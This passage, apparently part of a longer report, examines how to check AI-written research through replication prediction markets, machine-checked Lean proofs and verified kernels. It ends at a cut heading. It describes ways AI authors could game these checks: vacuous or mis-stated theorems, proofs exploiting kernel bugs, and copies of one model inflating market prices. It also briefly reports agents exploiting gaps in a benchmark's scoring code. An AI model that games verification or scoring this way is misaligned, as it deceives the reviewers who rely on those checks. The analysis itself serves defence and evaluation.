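A prediction market trades contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. In a replication market, the event is usually that a new study finds a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, describe a typical example:

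1. The organisers gave traders each original article, the preregistered plan for the replication and a definition of success.
2. Each trader received points worth $50 and had two weeks to bet for or against any of the claims.
3. When the replications were finished, a "will replicate" contract paid its full value if the replication had succeeded and nothing if it had failed. Points that a trader had never used earned nothing.

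Suppose a contract pays $1 if a claim replicates, and a trader thinks the chance of that is 75%. The contract is worth 75 cents to that trader, who expects to gain 15 cents on average by buying it at 60 cents. Buying pushes the price up, and traders who think replication is less likely push it down by selling. The final price is therefore a kind of average of the traders' estimates, weighted by how much each one bets. It is only roughly a probability, since a trader may run out of money before the price reaches their own estimate.

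In a small market, a buyer may find nobody willing to sell. An automated market maker solves this by always quoting a price. A common version, the logarithmic market scoring rule, uses the cost function

C(*q*) = *b* ln(Σ exp(*q*ᵢ/*b*)),

where *q*ᵢ is the number of shares sold so far on outcome *i*. A trader pays the difference between C after the purchase and C before it. The price of a "yes" share is exp(*q*_yes/*b*) divided by the sum of the same term for "yes" and "no". The constant *b* determines how many shares it takes to move the price.

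With *b* = 100 and no shares sold, the price is 0.50 and C is 100 ln 2, or about 69.3. If a trader buys 50 "yes" shares, C rises to 100 ln(e^0.5 + 1), or about 97.4. The trader pays the difference, about 28 points, and the price moves to about 0.62. Each "yes" share pays one point if the claim replicates, so the trader gains about 22 points if it does and loses about 28 if it doesn't.

A trader who believes the true probability is 0.62 should stop buying when the price reaches 0.62, because the next share would cost more than it is worth. That trader's expected profit is only about 3 points, so small improvements to a forecast earn little. If trading starts at 0.50, the organiser can lose at most *b* ln 2, or about 69 points, per claim.

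### How well people forecast

The simplest way to score a market is to count a price above 0.50 as a prediction of success. The Brier score, the mean squared gap between forecasts and outcomes, also takes confidence into account, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.80 scores 0.04 if the claim replicates and 0.64 if it fails. A forecast of 0.50 scores 0.25 either way.

Anna Dreber and colleagues ran the first replication markets alongside the Open Science Collaboration's psychology project and published the results in 2015. The markets correctly predicted the outcomes for 29 of 41 studies. Always predicting failure would have been correct for 25, the number that failed to replicate. A critical reanalysis, *Prediction Markets of Replicability*, found that the markets did not do significantly better than this rule, and that the second set of markets did much worse than the first.

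Michael Gordon and colleagues later pooled 103 replications from four market projects. *Predicting replicability* (Twardy, 2021) reports that the markets were right 73% of the time. Chandrashekar and colleagues report that surveys of the same forecasters were right 66% of the time and that market prices overestimated the replication rate by 14 percentage points. A rule based on the original p-value did nearly as well as the markets, since 74% of results with a p-value below 0.005 replicated, compared with 28% of results with higher p-values.

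In Chandrashekar and colleagues' own markets, the average price implied that 70% of the 28 studies would replicate, and 57% did. The correlation between price and outcome was 0.43, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.69. The markets and the survey each predicted 18 outcomes correctly, while predicting that every study would replicate would have been right for 16. The markets' Brier score was 0.22. A forecaster who knew the overall rate and gave every study a 57% chance would have scored a slightly worse 0.245, so the traders knew only a little about which studies would replicate.

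SCORE collected human forecasts on 3,000 papers in two ways. Replication Markets used surveys and trading. In the repliCATS project, small groups discussed each claim, and a formula combined their estimates. The Center for Open Science reports success rates of 76% and 78% for the two methods by the "best performing metric", which are the top of each method's range. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* (Mody and colleagues) gives medians of 73% for Replication Markets and 68% for repliCATS. Both methods had an AUC of 0.76, which is the probability that a claim that replicated had received a higher forecast than one that failed (0.5 is chance).

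These forecasts were tested on only 37 replications, so a score of 73% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 57% to 85%. Twardy, who led Replication Markets, wrote in 2021 that 80% to 90% should be possible, partly because the earlier markets were one-off events that gave traders no feedback. SCORE's results don't show such an improvement.

### Forecasts by programs

In early results, programs appeared to predict replication as well as people did. *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments* (Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues, 2019) reported 70% accuracy for statistical models trained and tested on four replication projects. Penn State researchers later built a market in which only bots traded. It was about 90% accurate, according to the university's Institute for Computational and Data Sciences, but it scored only 68 of 192 papers.

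The three automated systems in SCORE did worse. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, who describe the systems in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (2026), designed them to predict the judgements of human experts. The systems did this modestly well, but they could not distinguish claims that replicated from claims that didn't.

The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) was then open to anyone with an automated method for predicting replication. Teams received the text of each claim, details of the article and, where available, the effect size and p-value. They also had hundreds of earlier replication outcomes to train on.

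| Round | Claims | Teams whose best entry beat 0.25 | Replicated, top fifth of forecasts | Replicated, bottom fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | 4 points above the bottom fifth | – |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | 78% | 33% |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 61% | 29% |

After the first round, the organisers released its outcomes as extra training data. *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a preprint on those rounds, reports that median accuracy rose from 51% to 63% in the second round and median AUC from 0.53 to 0.66. The second-round AUC is still below the 0.76 of SCORE's human forecasters, though they assessed different claims.

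In the third round, the claims came from health research instead of SCORE. The programs still ranked them fairly well, but were overconfident about the claims they rated highest. The Center for Open Science suggests that teams had become used to the earlier replication rates of 52% and 55%, while the rate in this round was 46%. It also cautions that 41 claims is a small sample. A forecaster that switched from psychology papers to papers by AI agents would face a much larger change, and would have no record of outcomes from which to learn the new failure rate.

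The Center for Open Science wants models that consistently score below 0.20 before anyone relies on them to evaluate research. A well-calibrated forecaster who always says either 72% or 28% would score about 0.20 and be right 72% of the time, which is roughly what human markets have achieved.

### Markets that mix people and bots

A hybrid market might combine what bots learn from past replications with people's understanding of the study. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) tested this on 30 SCORE claims whose outcomes were still unpublished. They trained bots on 402 replications, using 41 features of each paper. Researchers from six fields then traded alongside the bots for 12 hours per event, with an automated market maker setting prices.

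Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that hybrid markets mostly matched or outperformed bots alone, but the final prices they published give little support for this. The hybrid markets' prices were on the right side of 0.50 for 16 of the 30 claims. The bots' prices were on the right side for 17, because they priced every claim above 0.50 and 17 replicated. The Brier scores work out at about 0.246 for the hybrid markets and 0.249 for the bots, hardly better than the 0.25 earned by predicting 50% every time. People traded without bots on 15 of the claims. Of those, their prices were on the right side for nine and the hybrid markets' prices for seven. With so few claims, these differences could easily be due to chance.

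### Forecasting machine learning experiments

Most forecasts about machine learning have concerned experiments that nobody has run yet. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave experts and language models descriptions of two competing methods from a paper and asked which had performed better. On 45 pairs from language research, including alignment, majority votes of five experts were right 48.9% of the time, while a version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier comparisons was right 64.4% of the time. On the full set of 1,585 pairs, the trained model was right 77% of the time, and models without this training did no better than chance.

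Newer models do better without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five models to predict how 269 proposed changes to a program would affect its score. Claude Opus 5.5 got the direction right 82% of the time, and its predictions explained about half the variation in the size of the effects. All five models underestimated large effects.

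Failures may be harder to predict than ordinary outcomes. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed forecasters the first fifth of 682 real training runs and asked them to predict the rest. The best language models did well on smooth curves, but no method reliably predicted which runs would fail.

The benchmark in *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to alignment research. Given a model and a dataset, a forecaster has to predict whether training on the data will make the model noticeably more prone to a failure such as deception or sycophancy. Leading models performed near chance when asked directly for a prediction. Chen and colleagues got better results by having an AI agent read the data and rate how strongly and how broadly it encouraged misbehaviour. A simple statistical model then combined those ratings with how often each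 failure had appeared in other training runs and how often the AI model showed it before training. This method had an AUC of 0.80 and a Brier score of 0.134.

That Brier score is far lower than any in the replication studies, but the right baseline is also lower than 0.25. Only about 22% of the possible failures occurred, so forecasting 22% every time would score about 0.17. The outcomes also came from multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect how the trained models behave in conversation.

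None of these studies tested forecasts of whether a reported result would replicate. To predict that, a forecaster has to judge both whether the idea is plausible and whether the researchers reported only their best run or made a mistake. Existing prediction markets offer little help. The forum post *How To Make Prediction Markets Useful For Alignment Work* complains that these markets cover when advanced AI will arrive and almost never cover findings that an alignment researcher could use. *AI Safety Research Futarchy* used markets to choose among proposed safety projects, but some of the contracts concerned whether a project would produce a paper and a conference would accept it, both of which can happen even if the result is false.

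### Choosing what to repeat

In a decision market, the prices determine which studies are replicated. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues let 162 social scientists trade on 41 online experiments. They announced beforehand that they would replicate the 12 studies with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two chosen at random from the remaining 17.

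Ten of the top 12 studies replicated (83%), against four of the bottom 12 (33%). If the team had repeated only the bottom 12, it would have found eight of the ten failures among these 24 studies (80%). The market's Brier score was 0.188, the best of the human markets described here. But that score came almost entirely from studies at the extremes, where forecasting should be easiest, so it is little evidence of how well the market forecasts studies in the middle.

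The results depended on how success was defined. Holzmeister and colleagues also tested whether each new effect was statistically compatible with the size of the original. By that test, six of the top 12 studies failed, but only three of the bottom 12 did. Traders had bet on whether an effect would be significant, so their prices were little use for predicting whether its size would be compatible with the original.

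The random picks give traders a reason to price every study carefully. Without them, a contract on a study in the middle could never pay out. To offset the low odds of selection, Holzmeister and colleagues multiplied payoffs by the inverse of a study's chance of being picked, so a contract on a study with a 2 in 17 chance would pay 8.5 times as much. Clearer Thinking, a group that replicates psychology studies, avoids the problem by choosing new papers at random and replicating them regardless of the forecasts on Metaculus, a forecasting site.

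The same design could work for AI-written research. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 claims from AI agents and can repeat only 100. It could repeat the 50 with the lowest prices and 50 drawn at random from the other 950. A contract on one of those 950 claims would pay 19 times its normal value if the claim was drawn and held up. It would pay nothing otherwise, and traders would get no refund if the claim was not drawn. Since one claim in 19 is drawn, a trader's average gain or loss would be the same as if the laboratory tested every claim. The random repetitions would also estimate the failure rate among the 950. If ten of the 50 failed, the rate for all 950 would probably be between 11% and 33%.

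But traders would be forecasting the result of the repetition, and an agent may fail to reproduce a true claim. In the last section's example, 80% of the claims were true, and the weaker agent reproduced 40% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. In that case 33% of repetitions would succeed, so an accurate market would have an average price of 0.33. A reader who took that price as the probability that a claim was true would greatly underestimate it.

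Markets also cost money. Chandrashekar and colleagues gave their traders a total of about $270 per claim to trade with in the first round and $160 in the second, and each trader had to spend time reading. An AI agent can repeat a small machine learning experiment for less than that, so running the experiment would often be cheaper than running a market. Forecasts are more useful for claims about large training runs, which cost far more to repeat. Cheap experiments could still help by giving traders quick feedback.

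### Few traders, insiders and manipulation

Prediction markets can have little trading even when many people take part. In Chandrashekar and colleagues' markets, 40 to 48 people traded on the average claim, but they made only about two trades each. *A prototype hybrid prediction market for estimating replicability of published work* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2023) reports that bots trading alone made no trades on five of 12 claims because they had seen nothing similar in training. When people joined in, the bots traded on four of those five.

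An automated market maker lets a single well-informed trader move the price, but it can't supply information that nobody has. If few people will trade, a survey may be enough. The correlation between survey forecasts and market prices was 0.82 in Chandrashekar and colleagues' study and 0.90 in Holzmeister and colleagues'. The forecasters took the survey before trading, so the two methods were not independent.

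Insiders are a problem if they can influence the outcome. Someone running the replication could bet on failure and then do the work badly, so Chandrashekar and colleagues barred members of the replication team from trading. But if someone at the original laboratory knows about ten failed runs that the paper left out, their bet against the claim gives other people useful information. A company could therefore let staff who had seen an agent's logs trade, as long as they took no part in repeating the work.

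An author might also buy shares to make a weak claim look sound. Suppose the author knows that a claim has a 30% chance of holding up, but raises its price from 0.50 to 0.80 in the market with *b* = 100. The author would buy about 139 shares for about 92 points. If the claim is certain to be tested, the author loses about 50 points on average, and another trader who knows the true odds can expect to gain about 58 by pushing the price back down to 0.30.

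If the laboratory repeats only low-priced claims and refunds bets on the rest, the high price prevents the test, so the author gets the 92 points back and loses nothing by manipulating the price. Drawing claims at random, scaling the payouts and giving no refunds restores the expected loss of 50 points. Even then, a company with a product to release might accept that loss to get a high price on a safety claim, so someone would need to limit how much interested parties could bet.

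Some contracts can never pay out, and a contract on whether a training method will keep a future model honest can't pay out until that model exists. Traders could instead bet on whether the method reduces lying in a current model on a new set of questions. That contract would pay out within days, but its price would be a forecast of the test result, not of whether the original claim is true.

### Traders who are copies of the author

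If AI agents trade on AI-written papers, some traders may run on the same model as the author and favour their own work. Bansal and colleagues could test for this bias because three of the five models in their study had also proposed the ideas being rated. After allowing for each model's general optimism, the three rated their own ideas only 0.01 standard deviations higher than the other models did, with a confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.08. This suggests that unintended bias is small, but the models had no incentive to overrate their own ideas, so the experiment doesn't show how they would behave if they had one.

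Shared mistakes are a bigger problem. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between the errors of any two is *ρ*, their average is worth as much as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.9, a hundred copies are worth about 1.1 independent forecasters. If the author missed a leaked test set, its copies will probably miss it too, and their agreement will make the price look much better supported than it is.

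Copies of a model can also outspend other traders. In the hybrid markets on 30 SCORE claims, each bot had $500 to trade per claim, while each person had $25. The bots could buy only one share at a time, which limited their influence. Without such a rule, many copies could hold the price at their shared estimate even when a person who had found the error traded against them. Giving all copies of a model a single budget would prevent this, though models from different companies may still share some mistakes.

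Repeating studies at random also offers some protection here. If copies of the AI author keep pricing false claims at 0.90, failed repetitions will eventually reveal the error, unless the same model runs the repetitions and makes the same mistake.

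## Machine-checked proofs

When copies of one model write a paper, predict whether it will hold up and repeat its experiments, they may all make the same mistake. This is less of a risk for mathematical results, because a computer can check a proof without using a language model. A proof assistant, which Ding and colleagues place in the top tier of their ranking of checks, applies fixed rules of logic and gives the same result whoever wrote the proof.

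Until recently, machine-checked proofs took too much work for most research. A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean, the proof assistant most popular among mathematicians.

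### From statement to verdict

Checking a theorem in Lean takes five steps:

1. Someone states the theorem in Lean's language. The statement relies on definitions that are also Lean code, many of them from Mathlib, a shared library with over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems.
2. A person or an AI system writes the proof, often as a series of short commands. Lean expands these into a proof term, an expression that spells out every inference.
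3. The kernel, the small part of Lean that decides whether a proof is valid, works out what the proof term proves and compares this with the statement.
4. Lean lists the axioms (unproved assumptions) that the proof uses. Ordinary mathematics needs only three standard ones, so a reader can reject a proof that uses any others.
5. Lean exports the proof as plain data, and other people run it through checkers that different programmers have written.

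The kernel can check proofs mechanically because Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type. A proof that A implies B, for instance, is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Checking it is much like checking that a function in an ordinary program receives and returns the right kind of data.

*The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) explains that an author can leave a gap in a Lean proof by writing "sorry", which closes any goal. The file still compiles, but Lean prints a warning and adds an extra axiom to the list of those the proof depends on.

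A dishonest author could also redefine a term so that the theorem looks right but means something else. Lean's *Comparator*, a tool for judging proofs from untrusted authors, guards against this. The reader writes a file that states the theorem and leaves the proof blank, and the author supplies a file with the same theorem and a proof. Comparator builds the author's file in a sandbox (an isolated environment), then checks that every definition behind the statement is identical in both files, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it.

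A reader who has done all this still has to trust several things:

- The statement and its definitions mean what the reader thinks they mean.
- Lean's logic is consistent. Hales cites a 1997 result that translates a similar logic into standard set theory with some extra assumptions about very large sets.
- The kernel implements that logic correctly.
- The surrounding software and the hardware work properly.

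Running several checkers on several machines reduces the risk of errors from faulty software or hardware. No checker can verify that the statement means what the reader intended, because the intention is not in the code.

### A valid proof of an empty claim

Suppose an AI research agent announces a proof that its training method never lowers a model's score. It writes `old` for the number of questions the model answered correctly before training and `new` for the number afterwards:

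```
theorem never_worse (old new : Nat) : new - old ≥ 0 :=
  Nat.zero_le _
```

Lean accepts this proof, but the theorem is true of any two natural numbers and has nothing to do with the training method. `Nat` stands for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, which include no negatives, so Lean sets the result to 0 when a larger number is subtracted from a smaller one. If the score falls from 3 to 2, the "change" is 2 − 3 = 0, which is at least 0. Replacing `Nat` with `Int`, which includes negative numbers, makes the theorem false, so no valid proof exists.

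Lean similarly defines any number divided by 0 as 0, so that division always gives an answer. If an agent defines the error rate as errors divided by questions answered, an untested model has an error rate of 0, and a theorem that the rate is below 5% would hold for it.

A theorem can also rest on an impossible condition. Here `errors t` is the number of errors that a learning program makes in its first `t` rounds:

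```
theorem no_errors (errors : Nat → Nat)
    (h : ∀ t, errors t < t) : ∀ t, errors t = 0 :=
  absurd (h 0) (Nat.not_lt_zero _)
```

No program can satisfy the condition `h`, although it looks mild. It requires fewer errors than rounds at every round, including round 0, where the number of errors would have to be below zero. The proof can then conclude that the program never makes an error, because any conclusion follows from a contradiction. A reader can catch this by also asking for a proof that at least one program satisfies `h`.

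*What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, published under a pseudonym, describes seven small Lean files that all compile, five of which appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Listing the axioms exposed two of the tricks, and rechecking the proof exposed one. Three others relied on altered definitions or types and passed every automatic check, including one by a second kernel. Only a person who read the definitions would notice them.

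### Mis-stated theorems

These mistakes also happen by accident. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. The Lean version compiles, but it allows zero, so it is false (0³ + 0³ = 0³) and nobody can prove it.

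An error that makes a statement false tends to come to light when every attempt at a proof fails. But an error that weakens the statement makes it easier to prove, so an AI agent that searches for any proof Lean will accept is more likely to succeed on the weakened version.

The company Axiom recently announced that its AI system had produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what the theorem means. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked all the definitions of the exceptional groups, and he considers the existence of the proof the best evidence that the statement is correct. The proof is good evidence that the list isn't missing a group, because a missing group would make the theorem false. It is much weaker evidence that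 no definition is too broad, because the theorem could still be true if one were.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of their theorems came with Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 (13%), the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main result, but a reader who saw that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed it did.

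Readers have found such problems by comparing the code with the mathematics. In the Zulip Chat Archive, a record of discussions among Lean users, a user who had written an earlier formalization of the Riemann hypothesis admitted misunderstanding how Lean handles restrictions on a function's domain, and rebuilt the project after another user pointed out the mistake.

### Bugs in the checkers

People found several bugs in Lean's kernel in the summer of 2026, often with the help of AI. Release notes from Lean (2026) credit Patrick Hulin and GPT-5.6 Sol with finding a bug that could make the kernel accept a proof of any statement. Hostile code had to run in the same process as the kernel to exploit it, so Comparator was safe.

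A more serious bug was found days later. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Lean's kernel accepted the proof, and so did nanoda, an independent checker. Kiran Gopinathan then reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, which showed that the fault was in the kernel. The kernel had skipped a check on certain nested definitions (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). The developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report. According to Lean (2026), the exploit worked even against Comparator.

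The two checkers had failed for unrelated reasons. Kumar had used a week-old copy of nanoda with its own bug, which its developer had since fixed, and the proof exploited the bugs in both checkers. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that storing proofs for independent checkers is worth the memory it takes. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) knows of no case in which a second checker caught a false proof that the kernel had passed. Two days later, de Moura, who created Lean, reported that an OpenAI researcher using a security-focused AI had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that the independent checker nanoda caught all of them. These mistakes came from a deliberate search for bugs, so they don't contradict Paulson's point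 about false proofs in practice, but they do show that the two programs have mostly different faults.

Some bugs lie outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean marking a nonsensical proof as correct because of a bug in a function that cuts out pieces of text.

Developers have since started to prove that the checkers themselves are correct. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes Mario Carneiro's project to verify a checker, which exposed one kernel bug. Carneiro's checker still had the same fault that Kumar exploited, because the proof had not yet reached that part of the code. In 2026, Joachim Breitner and Claude finished a different verified checker, con-leche. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that they proved that everything con-leche accepts has an interpretation in set theory. A contradiction has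 no such interpretation, so con-leche can't accept a proof of one unless set theory is inconsistent. The official Lean kernel checked this proof. A compiler bug could still cause a wrong verdict, but con-ron, a second version in another programming language, makes such a bug less likely to go unnoticed.

One worry behind this work was that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the requested proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports never having seen an agent exploit a bug in Lean without explicit instructions. But agents in the Google audit did exploit gaps in a benchmark's scoring code, so the precaution seems reasonable.

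### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from a known "trivial" set, lie on one line. The function is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages.

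A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Their members had examined four things:

1. **The statement.** Mathlib already contained a formal version of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
2. **Compilation.** Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and produced the same exported proof file.
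3. **The match.** Members wrote a file containing only the statement and its link to Mathlib. Two independent tools, one of them Comparator, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was the same.
4. **The proof.** Lean's kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several third-party checkers accepted the exported proof. Because the export was plain data, malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the statement more than a year before the proof, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have weakened it to make the proof easier. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Mathlib has to assign one, by a convention like 1/0 = 0, so the statement explicitly excludes that point.

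Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran a separate check using the archive Alpöge had published. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) covers five theorems, including an extension of the hypothesis to a wider family of functions. All 175,187 files compiled, the theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms, and Lean's kernel accepted every file. Nanoda then checked the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that the five results depend on and found no errors.

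Rubinstein ran these checks with Claude Code, a product of the company behind the proof. Claude ran programs with fixed rules, so its involvement is not the serious weakness it would be if it had judged the proof itself. Rubinstein published the scripts and logs so others could repeat the work, and Andrew Sutherland at MIT and several others ran their own checks.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce a version that proves the same five statements in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. In a run of about five hours, Rubinstein found that it passed all six kernels that come with Lean. The university's computers didn't allow Comparator's sandbox, but Sutherland's sandboxed runs gave the same result.

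A shorter proof is also easier for outsiders to check on their own equipment. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. Anthropic lent him access to a machine with 96 processor cores, but relying on a check run there also requires trusting that machine.

The theorem could now be false only if Mathlib's statement is wrong in a way that experts missed, all the checkers failed on the same proof, or set theory is inconsistent. Traditional review gives much less assurance. On the day of Alpöge's release, another mathematician posted a 940-page human-written draft of a proof by Alessandro Masullo, and Torres reports that readers using AI found problems in it within hours.

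### Accepted before anyone understands it

People can now be sure that the Riemann hypothesis is true without being able to explain why. Rubinstein's guide to the proof, a 265-page draft written with three AI systems, derives the hypothesis from a main inequality. It reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright.

In September 2026, two months before Alpöge's release, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to AI companies treating famous problems as a benchmark. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao and colleagues accept that AI can solve major problems, but argue that mathematicians want solutions mainly because finding them usually brings understanding. A company can therefore meet the benchmark without providing the understanding that mathematicians want.

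Whether anyone understands a machine-checked proof matters more for some uses of a theorem than for others. Mathematicians have published many results that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and a checked proof of the hypothesis would remove that assumption even if nobody understood the proof. Someone who wants to extend a proof's method, or to know what happens when one of its conditions nearly holds, does need to understand why it works.

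An AI-written explanation can differ from the proof that Lean checked, so it may not help a reader understand that proof. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, along with a faulty proof that factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)². When asked to write this proof in Lean, the model used the correct factors, and the code compiled. A user could have taken this to mean that the original proof was correct.

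Bastounis and colleagues found similar gaps in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. One estimate in the written paper uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five and is therefore weaker. Another bound differs in both its form and its proof. Because of these gaps, readers still have to review the written proof separately. The gaps don't cast doubt on the theorem, and Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong.

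Resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing has been proved to be, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't estimate how often an AI system will mistranslate an ordinary paper.

Mathematicians disagree about how fast to formalize the rest of their subject. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports a coordinated effort but warns that a hurried one would probably do lasting damage. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes a more modest use, in which mathematicians check their own papers with AI and Lean. The author already understands the argument, and Lean helps find mistakes in it.

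### Proofs about learning programs

A proof assistant can check theorems about machine learning. The perceptron, a simple learning algorithm from the 1950s, sorts examples into two classes. Each example is a vector *x* of length at most *R*, with a label *y* of +1 or −1. The algorithm keeps a weight vector *w*, which starts at zero, and predicts the label from the sign of *w*·*x*. After each mistake it adds *yx* to *w*.

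Suppose that some direction *u*, of length 1, separates the two classes by a margin *γ*, so that *y*(*u*·*x*) ≥ *γ* for every example. The number of mistakes then has a limit:

1. Each correction raises *u*·*w* by at least *γ*, so after *k* mistakes *u*·*w* ≥ *kγ*.
2. Each correction raises the squared length of *w* by at most *R*², because *w* was not pointing towards the right answer. After *k* mistakes, the length of *w* is at most *R*√*k*.
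3. Since *u*·*w* can't exceed the length of *w*, *kγ* ≤ *R*√*k*, and so *k* ≤ (*R*/*γ*)².

If *R* is 1 and *γ* is 0.1, the perceptron makes at most 100 mistakes, however many examples it sees. But if someone uses it to filter email, nobody can prove that next month's messages will have a margin of 0.1. That is an empirical claim, and only examining messages can support it.

Programmers can also prove that evaluation code works as intended. The scoring code for the Google audit's table problem doesn't reject answers with values in the wrong columns, and anyone who had tried to prove that it does would have found the error.

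Con-leche, which accepts or rejects other programs' answers, is a working example of evaluation code backed by a proof. Amazon's cloud company, AWS, takes a slightly different approach with Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. According to Lean's website, engineers write a model of Cedar in Lean and prove security properties of the model. They then run the model and the production code on the same inputs and compare the results. The proof covers the model, and the engineers rely on these tests to show that the production code behaves the same way.

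A proof also protects only the parts of a system it covers. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) discusses a bug in a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. Engineers had announced a project to verify all the system's core components in Lean, but the proofs established security properties for only certain parts.

An experiment can be flawed even if its scoring code is proved correct. In the 936-agent experiment, benchmark answers leaked into one study and inflated the measured accuracy. A proof that the program counted correct answers properly would not have revealed the leak. To discover one, a reader needs trustworthy records of which data the model saw.

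### How far guarantees can reach

Researchers have also proved facts about trained networks. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied small neural networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. The networks take in distances, angles and speeds, and score possible manoeuvres. Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that when another aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "no alert" stays on one side of a fixed threshold. The proof covers every input in that range, whereas testing can only sample them.

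The proof doesn't show that the system prevents collisions. That also depends on whether the sensors report the right distances, how the aircraft respond and whether the threshold was sensible, all of which engineers have to test. Each network also had only 300 neurons, and the property was easy to write as a formula. Nobody has a comparable formula for whether a language model's answer is honest.

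*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that developers could obtain useful guarantees about advanced AI. The approach has three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI system affects the world, a precise specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification within that model. The guarantee may be an upper limit on the probability of harm rather than a proof that harm is impossible.

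In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) replies that such proofs apply to a model of the world, not to the world itself. Proving that an AI system's actions won't harm people would require an accurate model of human biology and behaviour, and measurements that nobody knows how to make. If the model leaves out how the harm occurs, the system will be dangerous even though the proof is valid.

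The proofs of 2026 weaken one objection to guaranteed safety, that writing the proofs would take too much human labour. They do little to answer Dickson, because the Riemann hypothesis needed no model of the world and already had a precise statement that experts agreed on. Developers could avoid much of this difficulty by proving something more modest, that the program enforcing an AI agent's permissions never grants access outside a fixed list, as AWS does for its model of Cedar. They would still need experiments to find out whether an agent with only those permissions can cause serious harm.

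## Signed records of how a result was produced

A proof assistant can't show which test questions a model saw during training, or how many runs an agent tried before the one it reported. The evidence is usually a folder of logs that the agent or its owner could have edited. People who install software have a similar problem, because they rarely know how it was built. The tools software developers use to detect tampering could also protect the records of an AI experiment.

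### From a fingerprint to an attestation

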